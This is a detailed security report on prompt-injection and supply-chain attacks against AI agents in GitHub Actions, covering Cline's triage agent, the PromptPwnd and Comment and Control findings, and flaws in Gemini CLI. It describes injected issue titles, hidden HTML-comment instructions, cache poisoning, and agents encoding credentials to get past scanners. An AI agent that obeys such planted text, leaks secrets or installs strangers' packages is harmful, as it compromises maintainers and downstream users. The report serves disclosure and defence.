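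On 26 June, GitHub closed the path that the TanStack attacker had used to reach the release job. Workflows that outsiders can start still have read access to the default branch's cache, but by default they can no longer write to it. Pushes and scheduled runs keep write access, so projects can still fill the cache from trusted code. An author can restore write access for a `pull_request_target` workflow, but GitHub warns that this brings back the risk.

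The broadest change is to block the trigger altogether. In June, GitHub (2026) introduced policies that let administrators decide who can start workflows and which triggers are allowed. It later added a default policy that blocks `pull_request_target`, but only in public repositories without an event policy of their own. GitHub postponed enforcement from 2 November to 2 December and scheduled two trial periods of two hours each so that maintainers could see what would break.

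Some projects need time to stop using the trigger. In mid-November, Larson was still moving the last few repositories in Python's own GitHub organisation away from insecure triggers. A project whose review agent depends on `pull_request_target` can instead allow it for that workflow alone. This is better than allowing it everywhere, but the default block then doesn't protect the workflow in which an agent with an API key processes a stranger's pull request.

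GitHub has also begun to hold workflow runs it considers suspicious until a repository owner approves them, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*. Unlike the checkout protection, the hold can apply however a workflow fetches code, but it depends on GitHub recognising an attack and on the owner reading the request carefully.

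### Shell commands hidden in issues and comments

Blocking `pull_request_target` does not protect a workflow that mishandles the text of an issue. The attack on elementary-data used this weakness, known as shell-script injection. These two steps print the title of a new issue:

```yaml
# Unsafe: the title becomes part of the script
- run: echo "New issue ${{ github.event.issue.title }}"

# Safe: the script receives the title as a value
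- env:
    TITLE: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}
  run: echo "New issue $TITLE"
```

GitHub fills in the expression between the double braces before the shell reads the script, so in the first step, a title containing shell syntax can change what the script does. In the second step, the shell receives the script and the title separately and prints the title without treating it as code. Two of the hackerbot-claw attacks, on repositories belonging to Microsoft and Datadog, put the injected text in a branch name and a filename rather than a title or comment.

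On 1 September 2026, someone tried shell-script injection on many projects at once. The security company Radware found at least 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments in 61 public repositories (Owen, *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means*, 2026). Of these, 67 appeared within 43 minutes (Jornal 24 Horas, *Ataques em massa miram repositórios no GitHub; 61 atingidos em 1 hora*, 2026). Each contained a shell command inside an HTML comment, which GitHub does not show on the page but which remains in the text that a workflow receives.

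The commands in a post could run only if a workflow inserted its text into a shell script. Radware found evidence that they ran in two cases but could not say whether they had altered any code. Jornal 24 Horas, however, counted all 61 repositories as hit in its headline.

The campaign did not need a coding agent, and the projects it targeted could protect themselves by changing how their scripts handled text. Passing that text through an environment variable does not protect an agent, because the agent still has to read an issue's title to sort it.

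## Cline's issue-triage agent and the stolen npm token, February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers run in a code editor or from the command line. In December 2025, its maintainers set up another agent, Anthropic's Claude, to answer new issues in Cline's repository. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline on npm. The job that ran Claude had never held that token, but eight days earlier the security researcher Adnan Khan had described in *Clinejection* (2026) how a stranger could reach Cline's publishing tokens through that job by opening a single issue.

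### The triage workflow

Cline's maintainers added the workflow on 21 December 2025. It started whenever someone opened an issue, and one of its steps ran the Claude Code Action. An abridged version of that step looks like this:

```yaml
- uses: anthropics/claude-code-action@v1
  with:
    # Anyone with a GitHub account can start the agent
    allowed_non_write_users: "*"
    # "Bash" lets the agent run shell commands
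    claude_args: --allowedTools "Bash,Read,Write,Edit,..."
    # The title becomes part of the agent's instructions
    prompt: |
      Title: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}
```

The job had two credentials, an API key for Claude and a GITHUB_TOKEN with restricted permissions. The maintainers had followed the usual advice and kept the publishing tokens out of the job.

The maintainers were less careful with the agent's tools. An agent that answers bug reports needs only to read the code and post a reply, but this one could also edit files and run any command on the runner. The security company Aikido had already described this combination of an open trigger and a powerful agent, which it called PromptPwnd.

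### From an issue title to running code

Khan wrote an issue title that looked like a tool's error message, with instructions for Claude to install a helper package and then continue the triage. The package's address pointed to Cline's own repository, which probably made the request look routine, but the code came from a commit in a fork, as in the tj-actions attack.

An npm package can include a script that runs automatically during installation. Once Claude decided to install the package, the script ran before the model could inspect it. The command Claude approved contained nothing obviously harmful, so a model looking for suspicious commands might well have let it through. To stop the attack at this point, Claude would have had to refuse to install a package that a stranger had asked for.

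Khan tested this on a copy of Cline's repository that he controlled, using his own API key and a small change to the workflow to get more detailed logs. Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt, though he does not say how many he made. He did not try the rest of the attack on Cline. For the later steps, he relied on Cline's public workflow files and a technique he had already used in reports to other projects.

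### Replacing the release job's files

The triage job shared a cache with Cline's other workflows on the default branch, including the nightly release workflow. The release workflow ran at about 2 a.m. UTC and loaded its dependencies from the cache. An attacker who replaced the cached files could therefore run code in a job that handled the publishing tokens.

Nobody can change a cache entry after a job saves it, according to GitHub's *Dependency caching reference*. An attacker would have to delete the entry and save a new one under the same key, the name jobs use to look it up. Deleting an entry requires a token with write permission for GitHub Actions. The token in Cline's triage job lacked that permission, which blocked the simplest version of the attack.

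Khan's solution was to make GitHub delete the entries. A repository gets 10 GB of cache storage by default, and when it exceeds that limit, GitHub deletes the least recently used entries until the total fits. Code on the triage runner could save more than 10 GB of junk, wait for GitHub to delete the legitimate entries, and then save altered files under their keys.

The attacker could easily work out those cache keys. Cline's nightly workflow built them from the name of the runner's operating system and a hash of `package-lock.json`, the public file that records the exact version of each dependency. The hash ensured that the release job used a cache made for the current list of dependencies, but not that the cached files were the packages on that list.

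Willison (2026) writes that the triage and release workflows used the same cache key. Khan's account implies a broader problem, because any workflow on the default branch could write to the cache under any key, even if its file never mentioned caching. The maintainers therefore could not have determined whether they were safe by checking the triage workflow for a caching step.

Khan had published a tool called Cacheract that automates this kind of attack. When the release job unpacks an altered cache entry, Cacheract's files overwrite part of the checkout action on the runner's disk. The attacker's code then runs in place of the action's cleanup step at the end of the job, so an attacker did not need to hide malicious code in one of Cline's dependencies either. Pinning the checkout action to a commit hash would not help, because the runner has already downloaded the action when the cache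 overwrites it.

Cline's nightly workflow passed its extension-publishing tokens only to the step that uploaded the extension, but the altered cleanup step could still search the runner's memory for them.

As at TanStack, an intruder could use the first job to reach more than the secrets it held. Before giving an agent a shell, a maintainer has to check what the job can write to and which other jobs read from there.

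### GitHub's eviction change

The attack became much easier in November 2025, a month before Cline added its agent. Until then, GitHub removed excess cache entries only once every 24 hours. In *New date for enforcement of cache eviction policy* (2025), GitHub announced that it would check every hour instead, and postponed the change from mid-October to November.

With daily checks, an attacker's job would often have ended before GitHub freed the cache keys. The attacker would then have needed another job running at the right moment, and a legitimate workflow might have saved a clean entry first. With more frequent checks, one run of the triage workflow could flood the cache, wait for GitHub to free the keys, and plant the altered files.

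Khan dates the change to 20 November and says GitHub now evicts entries immediately. GitHub (2025) began letting owners pay for more than 10 GB of storage that day and said it would automatically evict the least recently used entries when a repository exceeded its limit. Whether eviction takes a few minutes or an hour makes little difference to the attack, as long as the attacker's code can keep the job running.

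GitHub meant the new schedule to control storage. When it announced the change, it warned owners that more frequent checks could make their workflows create and delete caches more often, but did not mention attacks. A maintainer who had judged the shared cache safe in October, because outsiders' jobs could not delete anything from it, would have had no obvious reason to check again.

### Nightly tokens that could publish production releases

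A nightly release is an automatic build of the latest code for people who want to try new features early. Cline protected its production releases better than its nightly ones. The production workflow did not load files from the cache, and Cline told Khan that production releases required a maintainer's approval.

On all three registries Cline used to distribute its software, a nightly token could also publish a production release. The division would have been reasonable if nightly tokens had been limited to nightly builds.

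Two of the registries, Microsoft's VS Code Marketplace and the open alternative OpenVSX, distribute extensions for code editors. Both issue tokens for a publisher's account, not for a single extension. Cline published its regular and nightly extensions from the same account, so a token used to publish the nightly extension could also publish the regular one.

npm lets owners limit a token to one package, but Cline published the nightly and production versions of its command-line tool as the same package, distinguished only by a version number such as `2.2.3-nightly.1771330659`. A token limited to that package could publish either.

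Storing the nightly and production tokens as separate secrets would not have solved this, because the registries gave both tokens the same permissions. Khan recommended a separate package name and a dedicated publisher account for nightly builds. Someone who stole a nightly token could then have attacked only the users who had chosen to test early versions.

The potential harm was large. Cline had recently celebrated five million installations of its extension. Editor extensions run with the user's full permissions, often on machines that hold source code and login keys, and many update automatically.

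### Unanswered reports and the wrong token

Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting form and by email. He wrote to a Cline developer a week later, messaged the company's chief executive on 18 January and sent another email on 7 February. He received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline fixed the vulnerability within 30 minutes, according to *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) by Snyk, a security company and partner of Cline.

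Cline also began replacing its publishing tokens that day. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan to say they had npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline that still worked. Khan forwarded the message to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked all the old tokens.

The company had also audited every release since 21 December. All the extension releases matched tagged versions in its repository, and the 41 versions on npm matched its source code. Cline concluded that nobody had published an unauthorised release and that users did not need to act. The audit was good evidence that no one had yet used a stolen token on the registries, but it could not show whether someone still had one.

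At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used a stolen npm token to publish Cline 2.3.0. Cline then wrote to Khan with a correction, saying that when it replaced its credentials on 9 February, it had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active.

Trying to log in with the old token would have revealed the mistake. Cline had a good reason to try after the anonymous email, which named npm. It later told Khan that it should have investigated his warning more carefully, and it called its slow response to his original report "unacceptable".

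### Eight hours on npm

According to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), which reproduces Cline's security advisory, the unauthorised version differed from the previous one only in an added install script. The script installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent that can run commands on its user's computer. The advisory applies only to the command-line tool, and Cline says its extensions for VS Code and JetBrains editors were not affected.

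StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged the compromised release, 2.3.0, 14 minutes after it appeared (Likhith, 2026, *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*). Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m. and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated seven minutes later. By then, 2.3.0 had been available for about eight hours and downloaded roughly 4,000 times.

That is close to the package's normal traffic. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, gives 418,545 downloads for the month up to 17 February, or about 4,600 every eight hours on average. The number of downloads does not equal the number of people affected, because one machine may download a package several times. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft's threat intelligence team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

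Security companies disagreed about how dangerous the added software was. Likhith warned that OpenClaw runs a permanent background service with access to the user's files and credentials, which could give an attacker lasting control. Plate, of Endor Labs, pointed out that the altered package neither installed nor started that service. He compared the attack to a prank and said affected users did not need to replace their credentials, whereas Snyk advised them to replace any that were accessible on the machine.

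Plate's assessment fits the package better, because Likhith mostly describes what OpenClaw can do once it is running. Cline's advisory also rates the incident as low severity, but that rating reflects what the publisher chose to install. The publisher could have used the same token to distribute a program that stole credentials from every machine that downloaded the update, including build machines.

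### How the attacker probably got the token

Cline's advisory refers to a "compromised npm publish token" but does not explain how someone obtained it. Neither do the letters that Khan published, though one acknowledges that the token had been exposed. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. But The Hacker News describes Khan's full sequence of steps and concludes that "this is exactly what happened", without offering new evidence.

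The best evidence of how the attack began comes from *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026). Michael Bargury investigated using Raptor, a security tool built on Claude Code, and GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. He found that an account called glthub-actions, spelled with a lower-case L in place of the first "i", forked Cline's repository on 28 January. Twelve minutes later, the account opened an issue and used its title to instruct Claude to install a package from that fork.

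The account closed the issue after five minutes and changed its title to "user error". Over the next three days, it opened and closed many more issues. Their wording closely followed Khan's tests, although he didn't publish his findings until almost two weeks later. Khan's mirror had been public, so anyone who found it could read the issues he had written there on 2 January.

In an update quoted in Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw*, Khan agrees that someone else found his proof of concept on the test repository and used it against Cline. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, he also stressed in the update that he did not carry out "overt testing" on Cline's own repository. Using a mirror protected Cline from his experiments, but a private mirror would also have kept the method from strangers while Cline left his reports unanswered.

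The package in the attacker's fork would have downloaded and run another script. The account later deleted that script, and Bargury could not recover it to see what it did. GH Archive records the issue but not whether Claude followed the instruction in its title.

Khan had meanwhile been watching Cline's public workflow runs. Between 31 January and 3 February, he saw several nightly releases fail at the checkout action's cleanup step with no output, which rarely happens with the genuine action. One run also loaded a cache entry that did not seem to contain the expected dependencies. Both signs fit Cacheract. The npm release workflow failed in the same way.

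These failures are fairly strong evidence that someone altered the cache, but they do not show that the attacker got the tokens in those runs. According to Khan, the cleanup step fails when the altered action file is malformed or incompatible with the runner. A successful attempt might have left no such trace. Khan also could not establish that the altered files came from the triage workflow, though he considered it the most obvious route.

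The timing supports his explanation. The suspicious issues began on 28 January, the failed releases followed within days, and on 10 February the anonymous emailer claimed to have working credentials. Cline had removed the triage workflow by then, so whoever used it to obtain the token must have done so earlier. Snyk's summary, in which an unknown person exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure, therefore combines the theft of the token and its use into one event.

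It is less clear who published version 2.3.0. Bargury attributes the theft and the publication to glthub-actions with high confidence, but he does not present a direct link between that account and the npm upload. He thinks its owner was probably a bug bounty hunter. The same account had tried a shell-injection attack on a New Relic test repository a day earlier, and the harmless change to Cline looked to him like a demonstration. But publishing an altered package to thousands of users goes well beyond showing a company that its stolen token works.

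### What Cline changed

Cline removed the workflows in which bots handled issues and pull requests. It also stopped its publishing workflows from using the cache. The second change would protect the release job even if an attacker got into another workflow, whether through an agent or an ordinary script. Each release takes a few minutes longer because the job has to download its dependencies again.

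Khan had recommended both measures, or at least a triage agent that could not run shell commands or edit files. Such an agent could not have installed the attacker's package. Cline told him it was working on a safer design with stricter limits on what the automation could do.

Snyk also advises projects never to insert an issue title directly into an agent's prompt. This is harder to follow, because a triage agent must read the title somehow. Instructions in a file or a tool's output can also influence the agent.

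After the unauthorised release, Cline said in its advisory that the project now published to npm through OIDC. Sources conflict on when this began. Likhith writes that all earlier legitimate releases had used OIDC, while Cline wrote in its letter of 11 February that its organisation's accounts had published every npm version. Plate's explanation is that Cline had turned on OIDC publishing but had not turned off publishing with ordinary tokens. npm recommends restricting token publishing once OIDC is in place.

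Turning it off would have stopped the 17 February attack, which came after Cline had removed the vulnerable workflow. An intruder could still have published during a nightly run, as the TanStack attacker did from a release job three months later.

The switch to OIDC also made the unauthorised version easier to spot. Unlike TanStack's malicious packages, it had no provenance record, and a user account, not GitHub Actions, had uploaded it. StepSecurity and Endor Labs noticed these differences.

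### What GitHub changed

GitHub later closed several parts of this route for all projects. Its announcement of the June 2026 limit on cache writes does not name the `issues` trigger, but that trigger meets both stated conditions because anyone can open an issue and the workflow runs from the default branch. GitHub also now tells workflow authors to treat files restored from a cache as untrusted.

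The same month, GitHub announced that npm version 12 would by default disable install scripts and dependencies fetched directly from Git. Khan's demonstration depended on both. The change blocks this convenient method, but an agent with a shell can still run code in many other ways.

The new cache rule also leaves a gap for agents, because it depends on who can trigger a workflow regardless of whose text the workflow reads. GitHub lets scheduled workflows and those a maintainer starts by hand keep full write access. If a project ran its triage agent every night on that day's issues, a stranger's instruction would reach an agent whose job can still write to the shared cache. Cline's workflow could apparently be started by hand, since its prompt could take an issue number entered by whoever started the run.

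## Credentials leaked through GitHub comments, December 2025 to April 2026

To reach Cline's publishing tokens, an attacker had to get from the triage agent's job to a release job. Stealing the credentials in the agent's own job can be much simpler, because the agent can post them on GitHub for the attacker to read. Between December 2025 and April 2026, researchers published demonstrations of this against agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub.

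### PromptPwnd

*PromptPwnd*, Daelman's December 2025 report for Aikido, describes a pattern he found in GitHub and GitLab pipelines. An attacker puts a prompt injection in an issue, pull request or commit message, and the agent then uses its tools and the job's credentials to leak a secret or change the repository. The report lists Gemini CLI, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and GitHub's AI Inference as affected.

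His main example was Google's repository for Gemini CLI, where a Gemini agent sorted new issues. The workflow passed each issue's title and body through environment variables, which prevents shell-script injection but not prompt injection. The job held a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud access token and a GITHUB_TOKEN that could write to issues and pull requests.

Daelman tested the workflow on a private fork with test credentials. He opened an issue about a broken login button and added instructions disguised as part of GEMINI.md, the file maintainers use to guide Gemini. The model followed them and replaced the issue's text with the API key and the GITHUB_TOKEN.

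Cline's agent could run any command, but Google's could run only four, one to print text and three to view, edit and comment on issues. Those are close to the minimum for a triage agent, but they were enough to leak the credentials. Daelman advises against letting agents write to issues or pull requests. This would have stopped his attack, but a triage agent would then need another way to deliver its answers.

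Google fixed the workflow within four days of his report.

The other products were vulnerable only with certain settings. By default, the Claude Code and Codex actions run only for people with write access to the repository. Cline had turned this check off. Daelman found that without it, an attacker could almost always get Claude to leak a privileged GITHUB_TOKEN, even if Claude fetched the hostile text itself rather than receiving it in the prompt. Codex was vulnerable only if the owner also changed a second setting, which by default removes the agent's administrator rights. AI Inference became vulnerable when the owner connected the model to GitHub's MCP (Model Context Protocol) server, which gives models tools for acting on GitHub.

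Aikido also said that the pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies, but it named none of them and its statement is the only support for the number. According to the report, only some of the workflows were confirmed to be exploitable, and some attacks required a collaborator's permissions. CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you* says that Aikido withheld some evidence while it helped companies fix their workflows. That is a good reason to withhold it, but it means outsiders cannot check the count. Aikido, which sells a scanner for such workflows, did not say that anyone had stolen secrets from these companies.

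### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan published *Comment And Control*, which describes a similar attack on three agents. He first found the attack in an Anthropic product, then tested it on others with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. The title plays on "command and control", the term for the servers that attackers use to direct machines they have taken over. This attack needs no such server because the instructions arrive and the credentials leave through GitHub.

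| Agent | Text the outsider controlled | Credentials exposed | Where they surfaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Anthropic API key and GITHUB_TOKEN | Review comment on the pull request, and the job's log |
| Gemini CLI Action | Title of an issue and comments on it | Gemini API key | Public comment on the issue |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Hidden part of an issue's body | GITHUB_TOKEN, a personal access token, a Copilot API token and a one-time job value | File committed to a pull request |

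Claude Code Security Review, a separate product from the action Cline used, checks pull requests for vulnerabilities and posts its findings as comments. It inserted the pull request's title directly into Claude's prompt, placed no limits on Claude's tools and passed all of the job's environment variables to Claude. Guan wrote a title that led Claude to run commands revealing the credentials. Claude reported the output as a security finding, and the action posted it as a comment.

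A stranger could not carry out this attack on every project that used the action, because a pull request from a fork normally gets no API key. The attack would work only if the project used `pull_request_target` or supplied secrets in some other way, or if the attacker was already a collaborator.

The restriction on forks did not stop the Gemini attack because it does not cover issues and comments. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, Guan added a fake section of "trusted content" after the genuine issue text. Gemini followed it instead of its safety instructions and posted its own API key.

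Copilot Agent, which GitHub now calls Copilot cloud agent, takes an issue and writes a pull request to resolve it. GitHub's *Application card* says that it responds only to people with write access, so a stranger cannot start it. Guan hid his instructions in an HTML comment in an issue, below a harmless request. A maintainer who read the issue on GitHub would see only the request and might assign it to Copilot, which received the hidden instructions too. This weakens maintainer approval, which is otherwise one of the strongest defences against prompt injection. A July 2026 version of the card lists a filter for hidden characters among the agent's protections.

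GitHub had also removed sensitive variables from the shell in which Copilot ran commands. But other processes on the same runner, including the shell's parent, still had them, and a command in the shell could read them from those processes. The malicious tj-actions code had likewise taken secrets from another process on its runner.

Attackers have tried similar methods outside researchers' tests. Microsoft (2026) observed prompt injection attempts, some hidden in HTML comments, in public repositories that used agents from several vendors. In one case, someone asked a triage agent to add "diagnostic telemetry" to a documentation page. The agent opened a pull request with code that would have stolen site visitors' login sessions if merged. The repository was a fork, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it to test which instructions worked.

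### Why a firewall does not stop the leak

Copilot Agent had a firewall that blocked connections to unknown servers. But GitHub says the firewall always allows the hosts Copilot uses to interact with GitHub, and Guan's attack needed only those hosts. Copilot committed a file containing the credentials to a pull request, and Guan downloaded it.

A firewall of this kind controls which destinations a program may contact, so it cannot block a commit containing stolen credentials while allowing one containing useful code, since both go to GitHub. Restricting the agent to a single repository would not help either, because the attacker would read the secret there. Blocking GitHub completely would prevent the agent from delivering its work.

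The firewall still makes it harder to send secrets to an attacker's own server, but GitHub says it "should not be considered a comprehensive security solution". It covers only processes the agent starts through its shell tool, so it does not apply to MCP servers or to setup steps that run before the agent.

The attacker must also be able to read what the agent posts. In a private repository, only people with access can see the agent's comments, so the method is most useful against public projects, where anyone can also open the issue that starts the attack.

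How much the attacker gains depends on which credentials the job holds. In the Claude and Gemini tests, the only credential that would have stayed valid after the job ended was a model API key, which cannot be used to change the repository. Guan warns that the same method can expose any other secret in the runner's environment. A project that also gave its review job a cloud key could lose much more.

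### Why scanners miss an altered credential

Before Copilot pushes a commit, GitHub scans the changes for text that matches a known credential format, such as the fixed letters at the start of a GitHub token. Like log masking, this scan only matches text, so it can miss an altered credential. In Guan's test, Copilot encoded the credentials before saving them, and the scanner did not block them.

A scanner could try to reverse the most common encodings, but it can't check every way to rewrite a string. A coding agent makes this worse because it can follow an attacker's instruction to change the text before posting it. The attacker chose the change, so they know how to undo it.

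Microsoft demonstrated this with the Claude Code Action. Its researchers presented the task as a compliance review and told Claude to alter the API key before writing it out. Claude would probably have refused to publish something that was obviously a key, but it wrote out the altered version, and GitHub's scanner did not recognise it. (The test also relied on a flaw in Claude Code that Anthropic fixed in May 2026.)

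Guan did not need to disguise the key in his Gemini test, where it appeared in full in an issue comment.

### Bounties, fixes and missing advisories

All three companies accepted Guan's reports and paid him small bounties. Anthropic received his first report in October 2025, according to The Next Web, and asked whether the method could also steal GitHub tokens, which it could. In November, the company paid him $100 and raised the flaw's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, a critical rating. VentureBeat's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* (2026) notes that Anthropic's bounty programme treats flaws in agent tools separately from those in model safety.

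Anthropic blocked the command Guan used to list the credentials and revised its documentation. Guan objects that other commands can reveal the same information, and recommends allowing only the tools an agent needs, because a list of forbidden commands will always miss some. He told SecurityWeek that the attack should still work with different instructions, although he had not attempted a full bypass of the fix (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*). His reasoning is sound because the review agent still had a shell and the credentials were still on the runner.

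Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to Gemini's system prompt, the instructions the model receives before any issue text. It did not change the agent's tools, so the agent could still access the API key.

GitHub initially closed the Copilot report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan then took apart Copilot's published code and showed that it contained a filter meant to keep these credentials from the agent's shell. GitHub reopened the report and paid him $500 in March 2026. It called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was looking for ways to restrict access further. GitHub's reply to Guan does not describe a completed fix, although VentureBeat writes that all three companies patched the flaws.

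None of the companies had published a security advisory or assigned a CVE identifier when Guan disclosed the attacks. A CVE identifier, like the one assigned to the tj-actions compromise, identifies an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws. Security tools use these entries to warn people who run a vulnerable version. The Next Web points out that without one, users who had pinned an older version might never learn they were exposed.

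The example workflow for Claude Code Security Review refers to the action by its main branch, so projects that copied it unchanged would have received Anthropic's fix automatically. Projects that pinned the action to a commit, as security advice usually recommends, would not have received it. An advisory would have helped them, mainly by telling them to keep untrusted pull requests away from the agent, because the fix blocked only one command.

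The Next Web attributes the silence partly to the lack of an established process for disclosing prompt injection flaws, which come from a model's behavior as much as from coding mistakes. But Anthropic had scored this flaw on the standard severity scale and changed its software in response, as it would for an ordinary vulnerability. Anthropic did assign a CVE identifier to a later flaw in Claude Code, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026).

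### Misconfiguration or product flaw

The companies' main defence is that they had told users not to give these agents untrusted text. Anthropic's documentation, *Claude Code Security Reviewer*, says the action "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests. It recommends requiring a maintainer's approval before workflows run for any outside contributor. However, Anthropic revised its security advice after Guan's report, so people who installed the action earlier may not have seen this warning.

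Anthropic had also warned users of the Claude Code Action, in *Security* (2025), that letting people without write access start the agent is "a significant security risk". It said owners should allow this only in workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as those that label issues. In its card, GitHub describes responsible use of AI as a "shared commitment" between the company and its customers. It also says Copilot gets only the secrets that owners have specifically added to its environment, not all those stored for the repository.

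This defence is strongest for Codex, where an owner has to change two safe defaults before Daelman's attack works. It is weaker for the Claude Code Action, even though it too has a safe default. Tenki, which sells a competing code reviewer, found that Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues let anyone start the agent, and that other repositories had copied it. Many maintainers will copy a vendor's example without reading a separate security page, and they can reasonably expect the vendor to have followed its own advice.

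Claude Code Security Review gave owners even less control. They could decide whose pull requests it reviewed, but none of its documented inputs limited Claude's tools. Anthropic gave the review agent an unrestricted shell, and owners would have had to modify the action to remove it. The warning about trusted pull requests also rules out much of the work a public project might want a security reviewer to do.

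Google's case is hard to blame on careless users, because the vulnerable workflow that Daelman found was in Google's own repository.

Guan's attack on Copilot only required the maintainer to assign an issue to the agent, which is how GitHub intends people to use it. It didn't depend on a risky setting. The stolen credentials included tokens held by Copilot's own processes, so an owner who had added no secrets to its environment could still have lost those tokens.

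## Flaws in the agent vendors' own repositories, April to November 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI develop their coding agents in public GitHub repositories, where they also use the agents to sort incoming issues. These repositories are attractive targets because anyone who can change an agent's code could deliver malicious code to the developers who install its next version. The vendors could be expected to follow their own security advice, so flaws in these repositories suggest that secrets do not leak only because customers ignore it.

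Elad Meged of the security company Novee demonstrated attacks on all three vendors' agents at the Black Hat USA conference in August 2026. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged stole pipeline secrets from the vendors' own repositories while the agents ran in their default configurations. Researchers at Pillar Security, GMO Flatt Security and Depi found further flaws in those repositories.

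The vendors used sandboxes, which restrict the files, processes and servers a program can reach. They also used filters that limited who could start an agent, which commands it could run and which websites it could open.

### Gemini CLI's trust in the checked-out repository

Gemini CLI loads settings from the folder in which it starts. In interactive use, a developer can decide whether to trust that folder. Pipelines run the program in headless mode, with no user present, and earlier versions trusted the folder automatically in that mode. In a build job, the folder usually contains the checked-out repository, so if the job checks out a stranger's pull request, the stranger may have written the settings.

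Gemini CLI could run its agent in a sandbox, but INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in the code that launches the sandbox. That code inserted text from a settings file in the repository into an operating-system command without sanitizing it. A malicious file could therefore run commands directly on the runner "before the agent's sandbox even initialized", according to a Novee report quoted by The Hacker News (2026).

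The commands in this attack ran before the model had read anything, so the attack did not depend on prompt injection or the model's cooperation. The attacker could look for any credential in the job.

Google fixed the flaw in April 2026 with version 0.39.1 of Gemini CLI and version 0.1.22 of its GitHub action. In its advisory, which Corgea's *Gemini CLI* reproduces, Google warned that the change might break existing pipelines. Maintainers who run the agent in headless mode must now review their workflows and configure folder trust themselves. The change protects projects whose maintainers do nothing, but a maintainer who fixes a broken pipeline by marking every folder as trusted would bring back the risk.

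Google rated the flaw 10.0, the highest possible score, under version 4 of the standard severity scale. INCIBE also lists a score of 7.8 under version 3.

### A command list that did not apply

The same advisory covered a second flaw, in the limits on which commands Gemini could run. In Daelman's attack of December 2025, Google's triage agent leaked credentials using only the four commands on its list. Lisichkin (2026), in *My Agentic Trust Issues*, found that such a list might not restrict the agent at all. Google's triage workflows ran Gemini CLI with the `--yolo` option, which approves every tool call automatically. With this option on, the program ignored the detailed list of permitted commands, so Gemini could run any command even if the workflow permitted only one for printing text.

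Lisichkin, who works for Pillar, first tried this on google/draco, another of Google's repositories. He opened a public issue that led the agent to post its parent process's environment variables there, including a Gemini API key and OIDC credentials. He blanked the issue immediately and reported the flaw on 16 April. The workflow was live and the credentials were real, and for a short time anyone could have read them.

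An attacker stood to gain more from the workflow in Gemini CLI's own repository. To guard against an attack on the GITHUB_TOKEN, the workflow passed the agent an empty value instead, with a comment explaining that the step ran on untrusted input. But the checkout step had already saved the token on disk, where the agent could read it.

That token could not change the code, but it could start other workflows. One of them had permission to change the code and let whoever started it choose which version to check out. An attacker could choose a version from their own fork, which would run in the more privileged job and leak that job's token. They could then use the token to push code to the main branch of Gemini CLI.

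Lisichkin tested this sequence on copies of the workflows in Pillar's own GitHub organisation. He kept the first job running for five minutes so that the stolen token stayed valid, and relaxed the system prompt so that Gemini would follow the injected instructions. His test therefore shows what a successful injection could have reached, but not how often Gemini would have followed one. The leak at google/draco is better evidence on that point. According to Lisichkin, the model had refused five researchers who asked for secrets by name, but followed his instructions because they never mentioned secrets.

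Google disabled the workflow in several repositories the day after his report and published the corrected versions a week later. These apply the command list even with `--yolo` on.

Google's own triage workflow did not benefit from this fix. It listed the permitted tools under an old setting name, as Lisichkin (2026), in *A WIF Of Fresh Access*, discovered in June:

```yaml
# Old name: Gemini CLI 0.46.0 ignores this list
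settings: |-
  {"coreTools": ["run_shell_command(echo)", "read_file"]}

# Current name: Gemini CLI enforces this list
settings: |-
  {"tools": {"core": ["run_shell_command(echo)", "read_file"]}}
```

The program found no list under the current name, so it allowed every tool. This again gave Google's agent an unrestricted shell, about two months after Google had fixed a maximum-severity flaw.

Lisichkin found this by accident while trying to steal a cloud login file using only the two tools on the list, one for reading files and one for printing text. He told the agent to print the file's contents in short pieces so that log masking would not detect them. The agent lost its place about 900 characters into a token of more than 3,000. Then the AI system generating his test prompts tried a Python command, which ran even though the list should have blocked it.

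The failed attempt suggests that a working list can make theft considerably harder, but it would not protect every credential, because a typical model API key is much shorter than 900 characters.

By June, the April attack on the GITHUB_TOKEN no longer worked, because Google had stopped the checkout step from saving the token. But the step that logged in to Google Cloud left a plain-text credentials file on the runner. An attacker with that file could act as the triage agent's service account, an identity that software uses in the cloud. That account could impersonate any other service account in the project, including one that could edit almost everything there.

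Google replied that the project was a sandbox used only for Gemini CLI triage, which limits what an attacker could have damaged at Google. The sandbox doesn't protect other organisations, because the excessive permission came from a setup script that Google recommended to users of its action.

Google changed the script so that the permission covers only one service account. It also tightened the tool restrictions and added the credentials file to a list of files Gemini may not read. The script change is probably the most durable fix, because it limits what an attacker can do even with the credentials file.

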